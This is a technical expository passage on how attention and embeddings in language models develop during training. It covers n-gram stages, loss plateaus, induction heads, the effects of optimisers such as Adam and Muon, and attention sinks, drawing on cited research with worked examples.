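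In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) followed five training runs of a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters. After 100 steps, 99.8% of the tokens the models generated were "the", commas or full stops. After 1,000 steps, 86.5% of their completions contained the phrase "of the first". The sampling method strongly favoured likely tokens, so these texts are more repetitive than text sampled directly from the models' probabilities would be. The models' probabilities were closest to unigram frequencies around step 1,000, and then to 2-, 3-, 4- and 5-gram probabilities in that order.

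It makes sense that a transformer learns token pairs before wider context, since the output matrix in the model of Im and colleagues first learns from the query token. Overall token frequencies are even easier to learn because they are useful at every position.

The order of the *n*-gram stages isn't specific to transformers. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compares more than 1,400 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Mamba and RWKV models, which carry a running summary of the text forward and have no softmax attention, went through the same stages. When Michaelov and colleagues trained a transformer, a Mamba and an RWKV model on the same text in the same order, the models' word probabilities had a correlation of at least 0.93 from step 80 onwards.

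At the peak of the unigram stage, three simple measures (a word's frequency, its 5-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to the context) explained 86% to 98% of the variation in the models' log-probabilities. The share then fell, but it stayed above half even in the largest models. Models trained on about 0.5 million tokens per step generally reached each stage in fewer steps than the Pythia models, which were trained on about 2 million per step, so the timing didn't depend only on the amount of text.

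Changes at the beginning of training are easy to miss. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) breaks the output matrices of several language models into features and tracks each feature's strength across checkpoints. In Pythia, many features peak between steps 16 and 128 and decay between steps 512 and 1,600. In Pythia-1B, 24.1% of the features follow this pattern, but the figure dropped to 0.02% in a second analysis that left out every checkpoint before step 256. The analysis of OLMo-2-7B had no checkpoints before step 150, so the scarcity of such features there doesn't show that this stage was absent.

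### Flat loss, then a sudden drop

When a model learns to use one particular token in a long context, the loss often hardly changes for a long time, then falls within a few steps. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) explain this in *The emergence of sparse attention* with a task in which only one of $T$ tokens matters. Each token is a random list of $d$ numbers, and the model has to apply a fixed linear transformation to the relevant one.

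Two quantities describe the model's progress. One is $w$, which measures how far the output weights have learned the transformation. It starts at zero and has a target of $\sqrt d$. The other is $\Delta a$, the lead of the relevant token's attention logit over the others. As long as the relevant token gets little attention, the equations reduce to approximately

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{e^{\Delta a}}{\sqrt d\,T}, \qquad \frac{d\,\Delta a}{dt} = \frac{w\,e^{\Delta a}}{\sqrt d\,T}.$$

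At the start, $w$ is zero, so only the output weights get a signal, and it is weak because the relevant token has just $1/T$ of the attention. As $w$ grows, the self-reinforcing loop described earlier begins, as better values sharpen attention, which improves the values further.

Dividing the second equation by the first and integrating gives $\Delta a = w^2/2$. This is the relation between logits and squared weights that Tian and colleagues found in *JoMA*. The equations can then be solved by hand. For 512 tokens of 64 numbers each, the solution is approximately:

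| Training time | $w$ (target 8) | Attention to the relevant token | Fall in loss so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2% | 0% |
| 3,500 | 1 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 4,900 | 2 | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| 5,120 | 3 | 15% | 11% |

After 4,900 units of time, the loss has fallen by less than 1%. By 220 units later, it has fallen by 11%, and the rest of the drop follows quickly. The plateau lasts about $1.25\sqrt d\,T$ units, so doubling the context length $T$ doubles the plateau. In simulations, Zucchet and colleagues found almost exactly this dependence on $T$ and $d$. The power law they fitted gives a plateau of about 5,600 units for this case.

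Zucchet and colleagues also trained two-layer transformers on a recall task, where the context consists of pairs of tokens and the model has to give the partner of the last token. Doubling the number of pairs made the plateau nearly five times as long. The researchers suspect the increase is so steep because two attention layers have to become selective together.

In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) tested whether attention causes the delay. Their one-layer transformer reads a list of numbers and has to output the sum of each neighbouring pair, modulo 17. The loss barely moved between steps 50 and 150, but the share of attention on the correct positions rose noticeably.

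They then multiplied the attention on the correct positions by 10, which shortened the plateau, and by 0.5 or 0.2, which lengthened it. When the model started with the attention weights and embeddings of a fully trained model, the remaining parts learned quickly without a significant plateau. When it started with a trained feed-forward layer or trained embeddings instead, the plateau remained. So attention is the bottleneck in this task. The main experiments used attention without a softmax, which rules out vanishing softmax gradients as the only explanation.

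During the plateau, the model mostly repeated the same token, and its internal representations of different positions became almost parallel, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95. Gopalani and Hu also found both symptoms early in the training of Pythia and OLMo. In *Focus and Dilution*, the embeddings themselves collapse onto one direction, whereas in Gopalani and Hu's model the collapse appeared only after the attention layer.

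A language model's overall loss usually falls smoothly. But when Chang and colleagues tracked a million individual predictions, they found that many improved or worsened suddenly. A smooth average can therefore hide many separate drops. Attention need not cause all of them. Zucchet and colleagues point out that plain feed-forward networks can also improve abruptly.

### Induction heads

The best-studied example of a sudden change in attention is the induction head, a mechanism for continuing a sequence that has already appeared in the context. Given "Ada Quill opened the door. Then Ada", it predicts "Quill". It needs two attention heads in different layers:

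1. In the earlier layer, each token attends to the token before it. The position of "Quill" now also carries the information that "Ada" came before.
2. In the later layer, the final "Ada" looks for a position that follows an earlier "Ada". It attends to "Quill" and raises the probability of that token.

*Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) studied how this mechanism develops. Most characters in its training sequences follow the bigram statistics of Shakespeare's text. Each sequence also has a few trigger characters, and each trigger always has the same successor within that sequence. These successors vary between sequences, so a model can predict them reliably only from context. A two-layer transformer predicted them with at least 95% accuracy, compared with around 55% for a one-layer model.

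To see which parts learn first, Bietti and colleagues used a simplified model with fixed random embeddings. When they trained all the remaining parts together, the model learned general bigram statistics quickly and the induction head more slowly. They also tried freezing parts of the model for the first 300 steps. Training only the attention weights during those steps achieved nothing. The output matrix could learn the right associations by itself while attention was nearly uniform, but the model's predictions remained poor until attention had also learned.

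The output matrix can learn to turn an attended character into a prediction of that same character even while attention is uniform. This is possible because when a trigger has appeared earlier, its successor is certain to be in the context, while other characters are there no more often than in any other sequence. The second layer's attention then learns to find the positions after the trigger, and finally the first layer's attention learns to look one token back. Bietti and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting, one gradient step on each of the three matrices in this order is enough to produce an induction head.

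Their analysis also shows how training filters out irrelevant tokens. Let $p(k)$ be the frequency of next token $k$ and $\mu_k$ the average input to the output matrix when $k$ comes next. Let $\hat\mu_k$ be the corresponding average if the model's predicted probabilities take the place of the actual next tokens. A gradient step then links $k$ to the direction

$$p(k)\,(\mu_k - \hat\mu_k).$$

If the model already predicts each next token with a probability equal to its overall frequency, $\hat\mu_k$ is the average over all inputs. Anything that is equally present whatever comes next then cancels out, as "the" did in the balanced cabinet example, even if the next tokens are not equally frequent. The unigram stage therefore also removes the part of the error signal that irrelevant tokens could otherwise pick up.

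*Birth of a Transformer* gives only a partial theory of how training moves from bigrams to the induction head. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) analyses a whole training run in a toy model and proves that the model switches sharply from 4-gram predictions to an induction head.

In language models trained on ordinary text, induction heads appear early. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, looked for them in checkpoints of three models with about a billion active parameters each. In OLMo 1B, they had formed by 23 billion tokens, less than 1% of training. OLMoE already had them at its first published checkpoint, after 20 billion tokens, so they may have formed earlier. These results roughly agree with those of Chen and colleagues, who found that Pythia-1B began to prefer the correct name from the context after about 2,000 steps, or 1.4% of its training.

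Attention sinks formed much later, making up half of all heads after 264 billion tokens in OLMo 1B and 419 billion in OLMoE. Highly concentrated attention early in training may therefore show that a head has found a useful token, while later it may just be a sink.

The early induction heads aren't necessarily the final ones. Of all the heads in the early or final set, only about a third were in both. Some early induction heads turned into attention sinks, and removing these heads no longer harmed the model's copying.

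### When a simpler solution causes the delay

A plateau can also last longer because the model has found an easy, partly correct solution. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on sequences from Markov chains, with new random transition probabilities for each sequence. To predict what follows a symbol such as 2, the model has to look up what followed earlier 2s in the same sequence.

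The two-layer models first gave every token the same probability. They then predicted each token by how often it had occurred in the sequence so far, and the loss stayed near the level of this unigram strategy for a long time before dropping quickly as the models switched to counting pairs of tokens. These counts come from a single context, unlike the corpus frequencies in the unigram stage described earlier. One-layer models never made the switch. When each token in the data depended on the previous two, models with three heads per layer went through another stage and reached the trigram solution, while models with a single head stopped at bigrams.

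Edelman and colleagues then changed the training data so that counting single tokens didn't help. The models learned to count pairs much faster, even when tested on the original kind of data, so the easier solution had been slowing them down.

This seems to contradict the copying experiment by Snell and colleagues, where informative counts made learning more reliable. But those counts show which input word corresponds to which output word, and the final solution needs that correspondence. In the Markov task, the unigram strategy requires the second layer to attend to all tokens equally, which the model has to unlearn.

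A simplified version of the model shows how the delay arises. The first gradient step pushes the second layer towards matching identical tokens, but it mostly pushes the first layer to look at the current token instead of the previous one. Looking one token back becomes dominant only after the second step. If the second layer learns slowly, the model has time to settle into the unigram strategy. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence that the second layer learns first is less clear in the full transformers.

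### What the embeddings learn first

Embeddings also take up information in a particular order. *Context Staircase* (Yao, Hang and Xu, 2026) ranks a token's statistics by how many other context tokens they involve. Order zero is the probability of each next token given only that the token is present. Order one also takes into account one other context token, order two takes two, and so on.

If the weights start small, an embedding at first learns mainly zeroth-order statistics. Each additional context token multiplies the gradient by another small embedding, so with starting weights of about 0.01, each higher order contributes roughly 100 times less than the one before. As the weights grow, this difference disappears and statistics of all orders influence the embedding. Yao and colleagues proved this for a feed-forward network that reads the sum of its input embeddings, and they observed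 the same sequence in attention-only models.

Learning the simplest statistics first is sometimes a disadvantage. When the task is to add two numbers modulo $M$, one number alone may give no information about the result. The embeddings of all numbers then first line up in the same direction, as in *Focus and Dilution*. With inputs from 1 to 20, learning was much slower when $M$ was 4, 5, 10 or 20. These values divide 20 evenly, so every result is equally likely whichever number comes first. In such a task, fixed random embeddings worked better at first than trainable ones because they kept the numbers distinct.

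The attention a token receives affects how much its embedding changes during training. In one experiment, every sequence contained a single number from 11 to 20, and the model had to say whether it was odd or even. All other tokens were random numbers from 21 to 60. These occur with both answers, which makes them common tokens in the sense of Tian and colleagues. Attention to them soon fell to almost zero. The gradient on an embedding depends on how much attention its token receives, so the embeddings of the common tokens then hardly changed. The embeddings of the informative numbers continued to grow and separated into odd and even.

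Yao and colleagues also trained an ordinary transformer with 0.7 billion parameters on 36 billion tokens and checked whether tokens with similar embeddings tend to have similar successors. For the 200 most frequent tokens, the correlation between the two similarities rose sharply at the beginning of training, peaked, and then declined to a stable level above zero, which fits an early bigram stage.

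The evidence that richer context came later is weaker. At every checkpoint, Yao and colleagues fitted a new probe to reconstruct the similarities between embeddings from order-one statistics. The error dropped early and stayed low. But order-one statistics include most of the simpler information. For example, a probe using only whether a comma had appeared earlier would give nearly the same result as the plain next-token probabilities, because most long contexts contain a comma. A low error therefore doesn't show that the embeddings encoded anything from the wider context.

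### What frequency explains without attention

In natural text, the $k$th most frequent word has a frequency roughly proportional to $1/k$ (Zipf's law), and this imbalance alone can determine what a model learns first. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (2025) studies a linear model that predicts the next token from the current one, without attention. On data that follows Zipf's law, gradient descent trains this model much more slowly as the vocabulary grows. Each token's row of weights changes only when that token occurs, so the row for the 100th most frequent word learns about 100 times more slowly than the row for the most frequent one.

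Uneven frequencies among next tokens have a similar effect. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024) proves for a simple dataset that gradient descent learns rare next tokens slowly. The same slow learning occurs in a linear model. A language model may therefore learn to predict "the" long before "lollipop", even if its attention is equally good in both cases.

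The same imbalance can affect more complex tasks. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) examines how models learn to compare things such as the areas of countries. In controlled experiments, the models went through a phase in which they relied on name frequency. The paper traces this phase to the Zipfian distribution of names in the training text.

The move from unigrams to bigrams is poor evidence that attention has learned to select predictive tokens. Token frequency and the direct path from the query token can explain it, and Mamba and RWKV show the same order without softmax attention. The later move to 5-grams also occurs in those models, so it shows that a model uses more context but not how the model finds the useful tokens. The experiments that froze or changed attention are better evidence, though they used small models and artificial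 tasks. If attention in a language model stayed uniform throughout training, the unigram and bigram stages should still appear, but the model should not learn to look up what followed an earlier occurrence of a word.

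## How do the optimiser and the data change which tokens win?

Under gradient descent, a frequent clue beats a rare one largely because each weight moves in proportion to its gradient, and frequent tokens get larger gradients. Language models are trained with other optimisers, mostly Adam and more recently Muon, which narrow the gap between frequent and rare tokens by rescaling the gradient before applying it. The training data also matter, because a clue can be too weak to detect, and in a small dataset a useless token can look like a perfect clue.

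### How Adam treats frequent and rare tokens

Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient ($m$) and one of its square ($v$). It updates the weight by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the gradient is steady, $m/\sqrt v$ is close to +1 or −1 whatever the gradient's size. Theorists therefore often replace Adam with sign descent, which moves every weight by exactly the learning rate in the direction that lowers the loss.

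In the earlier example, "the" fills half of the positions, "keys" 45% and "hinges" 5%. For this example, the table shows a hand calculation of one decoder step followed by one attention step, with a learning rate of 1 for gradient descent and 0.1 for sign descent.

| Contextual token | Decoder entry for "are", gradient descent | Decoder entry for "are", sign descent | Change in logit, gradient descent | Change in logit, sign descent |
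|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 0 | −0.0256 | −0.1 |
| keys | +0.1125 | +0.1 | +0.0138 | +0.1 |
| hinges | +0.0125 | +0.1 | −0.0010 | +0.1 |

With sign descent, the decoder learns as much about "hinges" as about "keys". "Hinges" then contributes more than the average, so its logit rises instead of falling, while the logit for "the" still falls.

Adam itself lies between the two. Suppose a weight has a gradient of size $g$ in a fraction $p$ of the steps and zero in the rest, when its token is absent. Then $m$ averages $pg$ and $\sqrt v$ is about $\sqrt p\,g$, so the average update is proportional to $\sqrt p$. A weight whose token appears in 1% of the batches changes a tenth as fast as one whose token appears in every batch, compared with a hundredth as fast under gradient descent.

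Sign descent also has a weakness, because a tiny gradient moves a parameter as far as a large one does. If 51% of the sentences continue with "are" and 49% with "is", the decoder entry of "the" moves by the full learning rate, as if "the" were a reliable clue to "are". Adam mostly avoids this with small batches, because the gradient for "the" keeps changing sign and so cancels in $m$ but not in $v$. With one sentence per batch, the average update is only about 2% of the learning rate.

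For next tokens, the evidence agrees with these calculations. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* proves that, in a simple model, gradient descent slows down on rare next tokens but sign descent doesn't. In its experiments on transformers, image networks and linear models, Adam was less sensitive than gradient descent to uneven class frequencies.

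However, no optimiser can make up for a token's absence from the data. Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026) calculated in *TIDE* that in 200 billion training tokens, the rarest tokens in their example would each appear about 1,660 times, and the most common 1.66 billion times. In a Llama-style model with a billion parameters, rare tokens' embeddings were shorter than those of common tokens and kept shrinking late in training.

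### Muon and the matrix as a whole

Adam rescales each weight separately, while Muon rescales a whole matrix at once. Any gradient matrix is a sum of simple patterns,

$$G = \sum_i s_i\, u_i v_i^\top,$$

where the $u_i$ are perpendicular to one another, as are the $v_i$, and the singular value $s_i$ is the strength of pattern $i$. Muon averages the gradient over recent steps and then sets every non-zero $s_i$ to 1.

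A matrix that links tokens to predictions stores each link as one such pattern. If the embeddings are perpendicular, links that occur often in the data have large singular values and rare links have small ones. Muon strengthens both at the same speed.

*Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proved that the optimiser affects how evenly a single matrix learns the $K$ facts it stores. Suppose a fifth of the facts make up 80% of the training data. If one gradient-descent step is large enough to learn the best-learned fact almost perfectly, the probability of the correct answer for the worst-learned fact still shrinks like $K^{-0.94}$, hardly better than a guess among $K$ answers. One Muon step gives the correct answers for all facts nearly the same probability.

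Sign descent learns all facts equally well if each fact has its own entries in the matrix, but if the embeddings overlap, the worst-known fact can end up with a probability that shrinks like $K^{-0.3}$. The hand calculation for "hinges" uses free tables, where every pair of tokens has its own entry, so it shows the best case for sign descent.

The same team trained a 160-million-parameter language model on web text and switched parts of it from Adam to Muon.

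| Parts trained with Muon | Validation loss after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| none | 3.92 |
| query and key matrices | 3.89 |
| value and output matrices of attention | 3.76 |
| value, output and feed-forward matrices | 3.59 |
| all of these | 3.57 |

Nearly all of Muon's gain comes from using it on the matrices that determine what an attended token contributes. It hardly helps when used on the query and key matrices, which determine where attention goes. In a second test, a model learned invented biographies of more than 200,000 people, some of whom appeared far more often than others. Every optimiser did well on the frequent names. On the rare ones, stochastic gradient descent did worst and Muon did best, but using Muon only for the query and key matrices again brought little improvement.

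Attention follows what the decoder has learned, so learning rare associations better should also shift attention towards rare predictive tokens. That shift is an inference, because Wang and colleagues didn't measure which tokens the attention selected.

### Which tokens win under Adam?

Tian and colleagues also trained their one-layer model on Syn-Small with Adam. Attention settled on different subsets of the distinct tokens depending on whether the learning rate was 0.1, 0.5 or 1, whereas under stochastic gradient descent it had concentrated on the most frequent distinct tokens.

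The preference for distinct tokens therefore seems more robust than the order among them. But these learning rates are extreme. At a rate of 1, a single step can raise a token's logit by about 1, which nearly triples its weight relative to a token whose logit doesn't change. Tian and colleagues left the analysis of Adam to future work.

A possible reason for the dependence on the learning rate comes from work on a different kind of model. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *Watch Your Step*, studied Adam with $\varepsilon = 0$ on networks in which multiplying all weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. If the learning rate decays fast enough, Adam finds the solution with the largest margin relative to its largest weight, as sign descent does. With a constant learning rate and more than two layers, no such general rule exists. The relative sizes of the entries in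 $v$ settle at values that depend on the whole course of training, so the final solution depends on the starting weights.

Softmax attention doesn't belong to this class of networks, so the result can't explain the Syn-Small experiment by itself. It does show that Adam can have a lasting memory of early training that sign descent lacks. *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (2025) gives convergence rates for Adam, sign descent and a method related to Muon, but only for linear models, and names self-attention as a next step.

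### A proof for Muon with softmax attention

*Theoretical Analysis of Muon on Transformers for Next-Token Prediction*, a November 2026 paper, studies a one-layer transformer whose weights all start at zero. It splits training into two phases.

In the first phase, Muon trains only the prediction matrix, on single-token contexts. Each token has exactly one next token; for example, "are" always follows "keys". The correct next token's score leads every other score by exactly the sum of all step sizes so far. With steps that shrink as $1/\sqrt t$, this lead grows like $\sqrt t$, compared with $\ln t$ under gradient descent.

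In the second phase, the prediction matrix stays fixed and Muon trains attention on full contexts. The theorem needs three assumptions about these contexts:

- Every context contains the "correct" token, the one that the first phase linked to the right continuation.
- The correct token occurs at least as often as any other token in the context.
- A single attention matrix exists that gives the correct token the highest logit in every training context.

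If the first phase is long enough and the second starts with small enough steps, attention concentrates entirely on the correct token. The loss from misplaced attention shrinks roughly like $e^{-C\sqrt t}$ for some constant $C$.

Attention grows much more slowly under gradient descent. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) studies a minimal attention model with a squared loss and finds that the attention matrix grows only like $\ln t$. In *Scan and Snap*, attention freezes because the steps shrink with the error. Muon discards the gradient's size, so this freezing may not occur with it. Testing this would require training both parts together, which the proof doesn't cover.

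An appendix extends the proof to a family of optimisers that includes normalised gradient descent with momentum. That method approaches its own maximum-margin solution at the same guaranteed rate as Muon, with a gap of order $\ln t/\sqrt t$, so Muon's special treatment of matrices isn't what makes it faster in this theory.

In this setting, the choice of optimiser doesn't change which token wins, because models trained with any of the optimisers end up attending to the same correct tokens in the training contexts. The optimisers differ in how the margin is measured. The margin is the smallest lead of a correct token's logit divided by the size of the attention matrix. That size is the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of all squared entries) for gradient descent and the spectral norm (the largest singular value) for Muon.

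The paper has a matching theorem for Adam with a fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. Like gradient descent, Adam approaches the Frobenius solution, and the guaranteed bound on the gap shrinks no faster than $1/\ln t$. The gradients eventually become much smaller than $\varepsilon$, so the denominator is nearly constant and Adam behaves like gradient descent with a learning rate of $\eta/\varepsilon$. Gronich and Vardi set $\varepsilon$ to zero because it usually stays negligible in practice, so the theorem probably describes a stage that ordinary training doesn't reach.

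After 20,000 steps in simulations with 64 tokens and 1,024 contexts, Muon was closer to the spectral solution and Adam was closer to the Frobenius solution. The main experiments don't include plain gradient descent.

The theorem also covers some new contexts. For a given query, the difference between two tokens' logits doesn't depend on the rest of the context, so if "keys" beat "box" in one training context and "box" beat "lid" in another, "keys" will also beat "lid" in a context that wasn't in the training data.

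The second assumption is the most limiting for the competition between predictive and common tokens, because it excludes contexts where a common token occurs more often than the predictive one. In "The keys to the cabinet", for example, "the" occurs twice and "keys" once. The theorem therefore shows that Muon can sharpen attention to a token that occurs at least as often as its competitors, but not that a predictive token can draw more attention than a more frequent one.

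### How faint can a clue be?

In the settings so far, a token either carries information or doesn't, and the model can tell tokens apart perfectly. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* (Barnfield, Cui and Lu, 2025) examines how strong a signal has to be for the model to detect it when every token is noisy. Each sequence has $L$ tokens, and each token is a list of random numbers. In positive sequences, $R$ of the tokens also contain a fixed signal direction $\xi$ of length 1, multiplied by a strength $\theta$. Negative sequences contain only noise. The model has to tell the two apart, although the signal's position changes from one sequence to the next.

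A linear classifier can average all tokens, but that dilutes the signal to $\theta R/L$ and reduces the noise only to about $1/\sqrt L$. If $R$ stays fixed, $\theta$ must therefore grow faster than $\sqrt L$ for the error to vanish. Giving the classifier separate weights for every position doesn't help. Attention can manage with a signal just above

$$\theta = \sqrt{2\ln L},$$

which is about the size of the largest of $L$ random noise values. An informative token only has to stand out from the loudest noise token. For 1,000 tokens, this is 3.7, compared with $\sqrt L \approx 32$. For a million tokens, it is 5.3 compared with 1,000.

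The advantage depends on the softmax. When Barnfield and colleagues replaced it with a function that scores each token separately, such as a sigmoid, the model again needed a signal of order $\sqrt L$. The softmax can make the noise tokens' combined share of the weight negligible, but with separate scoring their many small weights add up.

These thresholds describe the best possible weights, not what training finds. For training, Barnfield and colleagues kept the sequence length fixed and let the number of sequences grow in proportion to the embedding length. They followed the model through its first two gradient steps from zero:

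1. After one step, the output weights point partly towards the signal. The query vector is still zero, as attention was after the first step in the earlier models.
2. After the second step, the query vector also aligns with the signal, and attention begins to favour the informative tokens.

Then they froze the query vector and trained the output weights fully on new data.

Attention is uniform at the first training step, which limits how well the output weights align with the signal. For sequences of 10 tokens, three of them informative, the paper's formula gives a cosine similarity of 0.75 between the two, assuming a signal strength of 6, 20% positive sequences and as many training sequences as embedding dimensions. The similarity falls to 0.11 if the three informative tokens are among 1,000. The query's misalignment after the second step shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of training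 sequences.

The query can also end up pointing away from the signal, so attention avoids the informative tokens. This can happen when positive sequences are rare, because the negative ones then dominate the gradient. A large enough first step on the bias term prevents this by letting the model learn early that most sequences are negative. The unigram stage of a language model may help in a similar way.

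### Finding the direction without labels

In *Asymptotic Signal Subspace Recovery in Softmax Attention Models*, Truong (June 2026) follows training to its end on nearly the same data. Truong trains only the query vector, with its length fixed at 1, to maximise the average squared length of the attention output, without using labels or next tokens. This objective favours the signal because the noise in different tokens partly cancels in an average, while the signal adds up.

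Truong proved that the query converges to $\xi$ or $-\xi$ if the numbers of informative and noise tokens both grow without limit, the signal strength and the softmax sharpness $\beta$ stay bounded, and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. A query of $-\xi$ gives the informative tokens less weight than the noise. A hand calculation for long sequences suggests that the query rarely converges to $-\xi$, because a random starting query is almost perpendicular to the signal and the objective then pushes it towards $+\xi$.

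In simulations, the query learned the direction with 500 informative tokens and up to 10,000 noise tokens, but this doesn't make attention sparse. Each informative token gets on average only $e^{\beta\theta}$ times the weight of a noise token, so if $\beta\theta$ is bounded, noise tokens can still receive most of the attention when there are enough of them. For $\beta\theta = 2$, 500 informative tokens among 10,000 noise tokens receive 27% of the attention, up from 5%. Truong's corollary about attention that ignores the noise completely requires informative tokens to outnumber noise tokens by an ever larger factor, whereas in a long text with a few clues, noise tokens outnumber informative ones.

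In both models, all informative tokens share one direction, so the query only has to align with it. In text, "keys" and "rain" may help predict different next tokens without having anything in common.

### Common tokens that look distinct

A small dataset can mislead attention even without noise. Suppose that a word appears in half of all sequences, regardless of what comes next, and that the training data contain five sequences for each of two next tokens. The word is missing from all five sequences of one kind with a probability of $(1/2)^5 = 1/32$. The chance that it appears with exactly one of the two next tokens is

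$$2 \times \frac{1}{32} \times \frac{31}{32} \approx 6.1\%.$$

Among 100 such words, about six would look like perfect clues. Others would come close, because the two counts have an 11% chance of differing by at least three.

More data solves the problem for this word, but rarer words then have the same problem. The table gives the chance that a word looks distinct by accident.

| The word appears in | 5 sequences per next token | 50 sequences per next token |
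|---|---|---|
| 50% of sequences | 6.1% | practically 0% |
| 10% of sequences | 48% | 1.0% |
| 1% of sequences | 9.3% | 48% |

Tian and colleagues point out that larger datasets suppress tokens that look distinct by accident, and they suggest that prior knowledge might do the same with less data. Gradient descent also gives some protection because it favours frequent tokens. The tokens most likely to look distinct by accident have appeared only once or twice, so they get small decoder entries and little attention.

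The model can predict wrongly when an accidental clue is more frequent than the real one. Suppose the accidental clue "old" appears in three of the five "are" sequences and no "is" sequences, while the real clue "hinge" appears in only one "is" sequence. If each word fills the same fraction of positions in the sequences where it occurs, the first gradient step makes the decoder entries for "old" three times as large as those for "hinge". In a new "is" sequence that contains each word once and no other clue, "old" outweighs "hinge" and the model predicts "are". If the real clue were instead "key", and it appeared in all five "is" sequences, it would outweigh "old" and the prediction would be right. Once the model fits its ten training sequences, little training error remains to correct the mistake.

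Sign descent would give "old" and "hinge" entries of the same size, so the real clue would at least match the common word. But it would do the same for a word that appeared only once, by accident. An optimiser that gives rare clues more weight also gives rare coincidences more weight, so training with Adam or Muon may need more data to separate the two. None of the experiments described here tested this.

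### When attention fits noise

Attention can also fit training examples that are wrong. If a typo changes "are" to "is" in "The keys to Anna's cabinet are", the model can fit the sentence by attending to "Anna", provided the name appears in no other training example. This is harmless as long as the name stays rare, because the model still uses "keys" to predict the verb in every other sentence, but it causes errors when new text contains "Anna" in sentences that should continue with "are".

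*Benign Overfitting in Token Selection of Attention Mechanism* (2024) analyses this kind of problem when some training labels are wrong. It distinguishes cases where attention doesn't fit the wrong labels from "benign overfitting", where the model fits them but still predicts new examples well.

Barnfield and colleagues found that when the query learns from too little data, it aligns poorly with the signal and attention amplifies noise. The model can then do worse on new sequences than a linear classifier that weights all tokens equally. If the query stays frozen, training the output weights on unlimited further data doesn't fix this, because those weights only receive the average that attention has already formed.

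## Do trained language models give common tokens less weight?

Trained language models often give their largest attention weights to tokens that hardly help predict the next word, such as the start-of-text marker or a full stop. Much of this weight is a side effect of the softmax, and a token's weight alone doesn't determine its influence on the output. These large weights therefore don't necessarily contradict the idea that training moves attention away from common tokens.

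### Which tokens get the most attention

Kobyzev, Ghaddar and colleagues (2025), in *Integral Transformer*, measured where attention goes in a standard model with 1.2 billion parameters and 22 layers. They took 1,600 samples from eight benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, and a program labelled each word's part of speech. They then sorted the tokens into four groups:

- special tokens (such as the marker for the beginning of the text) and punctuation
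- content words, such as nouns, verbs and adjectives
- function words, such as articles, prepositions and pronouns
- numbers, symbols and everything else

When the model processed the answer to a question, special tokens and punctuation got the highest weights.

This result is less of a problem for the theory than it seems, because the typical common tokens, "the" and "to", are function words, which are not in the group that receives the most attention. That group also combines punctuation with the beginning marker, which receives a lot of attention on its own. The result shows that much attention goes to uninformative tokens, but not that it goes to common words.

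The size of the differences is also hard to judge. Kobyzev and colleagues passed the four group scores through a softmax before plotting them, which preserves their order but compresses the gaps. If one group had 70% of the attention and the others 10% each, the plot would show 38% for the first group and 21% for each of the others. A group with all the attention would appear at 48%.

### Why attention needs somewhere to go

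A head's attention weights always sum to one, so it can't ignore every token. An induction head, for example, has nothing to look up when a word occurs for the first time. If 100 earlier tokens then all had a logit of zero, the head would average their unrelated value vectors and output noise.

An attention sink solves this problem. Suppose the first token has a logit of 7 and the other 99 have a logit of zero. The first token then gets 92% of the attention, and if its value vector is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing to the model's calculation. If one of the other tokens is useful and has a logit of 10, that token still gets 95% of the attention. The sink therefore works like a threshold that a useful token's logit has to exceed.

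*One Token Is Enough* (2026), a paper on diffusion language models (which fill in many positions of a text at once), gives a general argument that attention to short value vectors leaves the model's representations nearly unchanged. A head's output can't be longer than the weighted average of the value vectors' lengths, so it is short when most of the attention goes to short vectors.

The earlier update rule, which changes a token's logit by its share of attention times the gap between its contribution and the average, can also produce a sink. Suppose ten tokens have equal shares. Nine of them make the prediction slightly worse, with contributions of −0.1, and the tenth contributes nothing. The average is −0.09, so the tenth token's logit rises by 0.009 while each of the others falls by 0.001. A token that contributes nothing loses attention when the context contains a good clue, but gains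 attention when the other tokens are misleading. Every context in the cabinet example contains a good clue, so "the" only loses attention there.

### When sinks appear

*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) counts a head as having a sink if the first token's average weight is above 0.3 in sequences of 64 tokens. The table gives the share of such heads for three kinds of input.

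| Model | Ordinary text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77% | 70% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92% | 90% | 0% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99% | 91% | 0% |

Most sinks still appear when the text is a random string of tokens, so they depend mainly on position and not on which word comes first. In Mistral and the Llama models, they disappear when the text is one token repeated, because all positions then have identical internal representations. GPT-2's sinks remain, probably because it adds a learned vector for each position. However, Gu and colleagues also cite earlier work that found sinks at no fixed position, on some words with little meaning of their own.

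To see when sinks form, they trained small Llama-style models with about 60 million parameters, not counting embeddings. Sinks emerged between steps 1,000 and 2,000, after one to two billion tokens, and became more pronounced with further training. By the end, 18% of heads had a sink. This is compatible with Xu's finding that sinks took 264 billion tokens to spread to half of the heads in OLMo 1B, since the first sinks can form long before most heads have one. Sinks also differ from the early focus on frequent tokens in *Focus and Dilution*, because that focus later fades.

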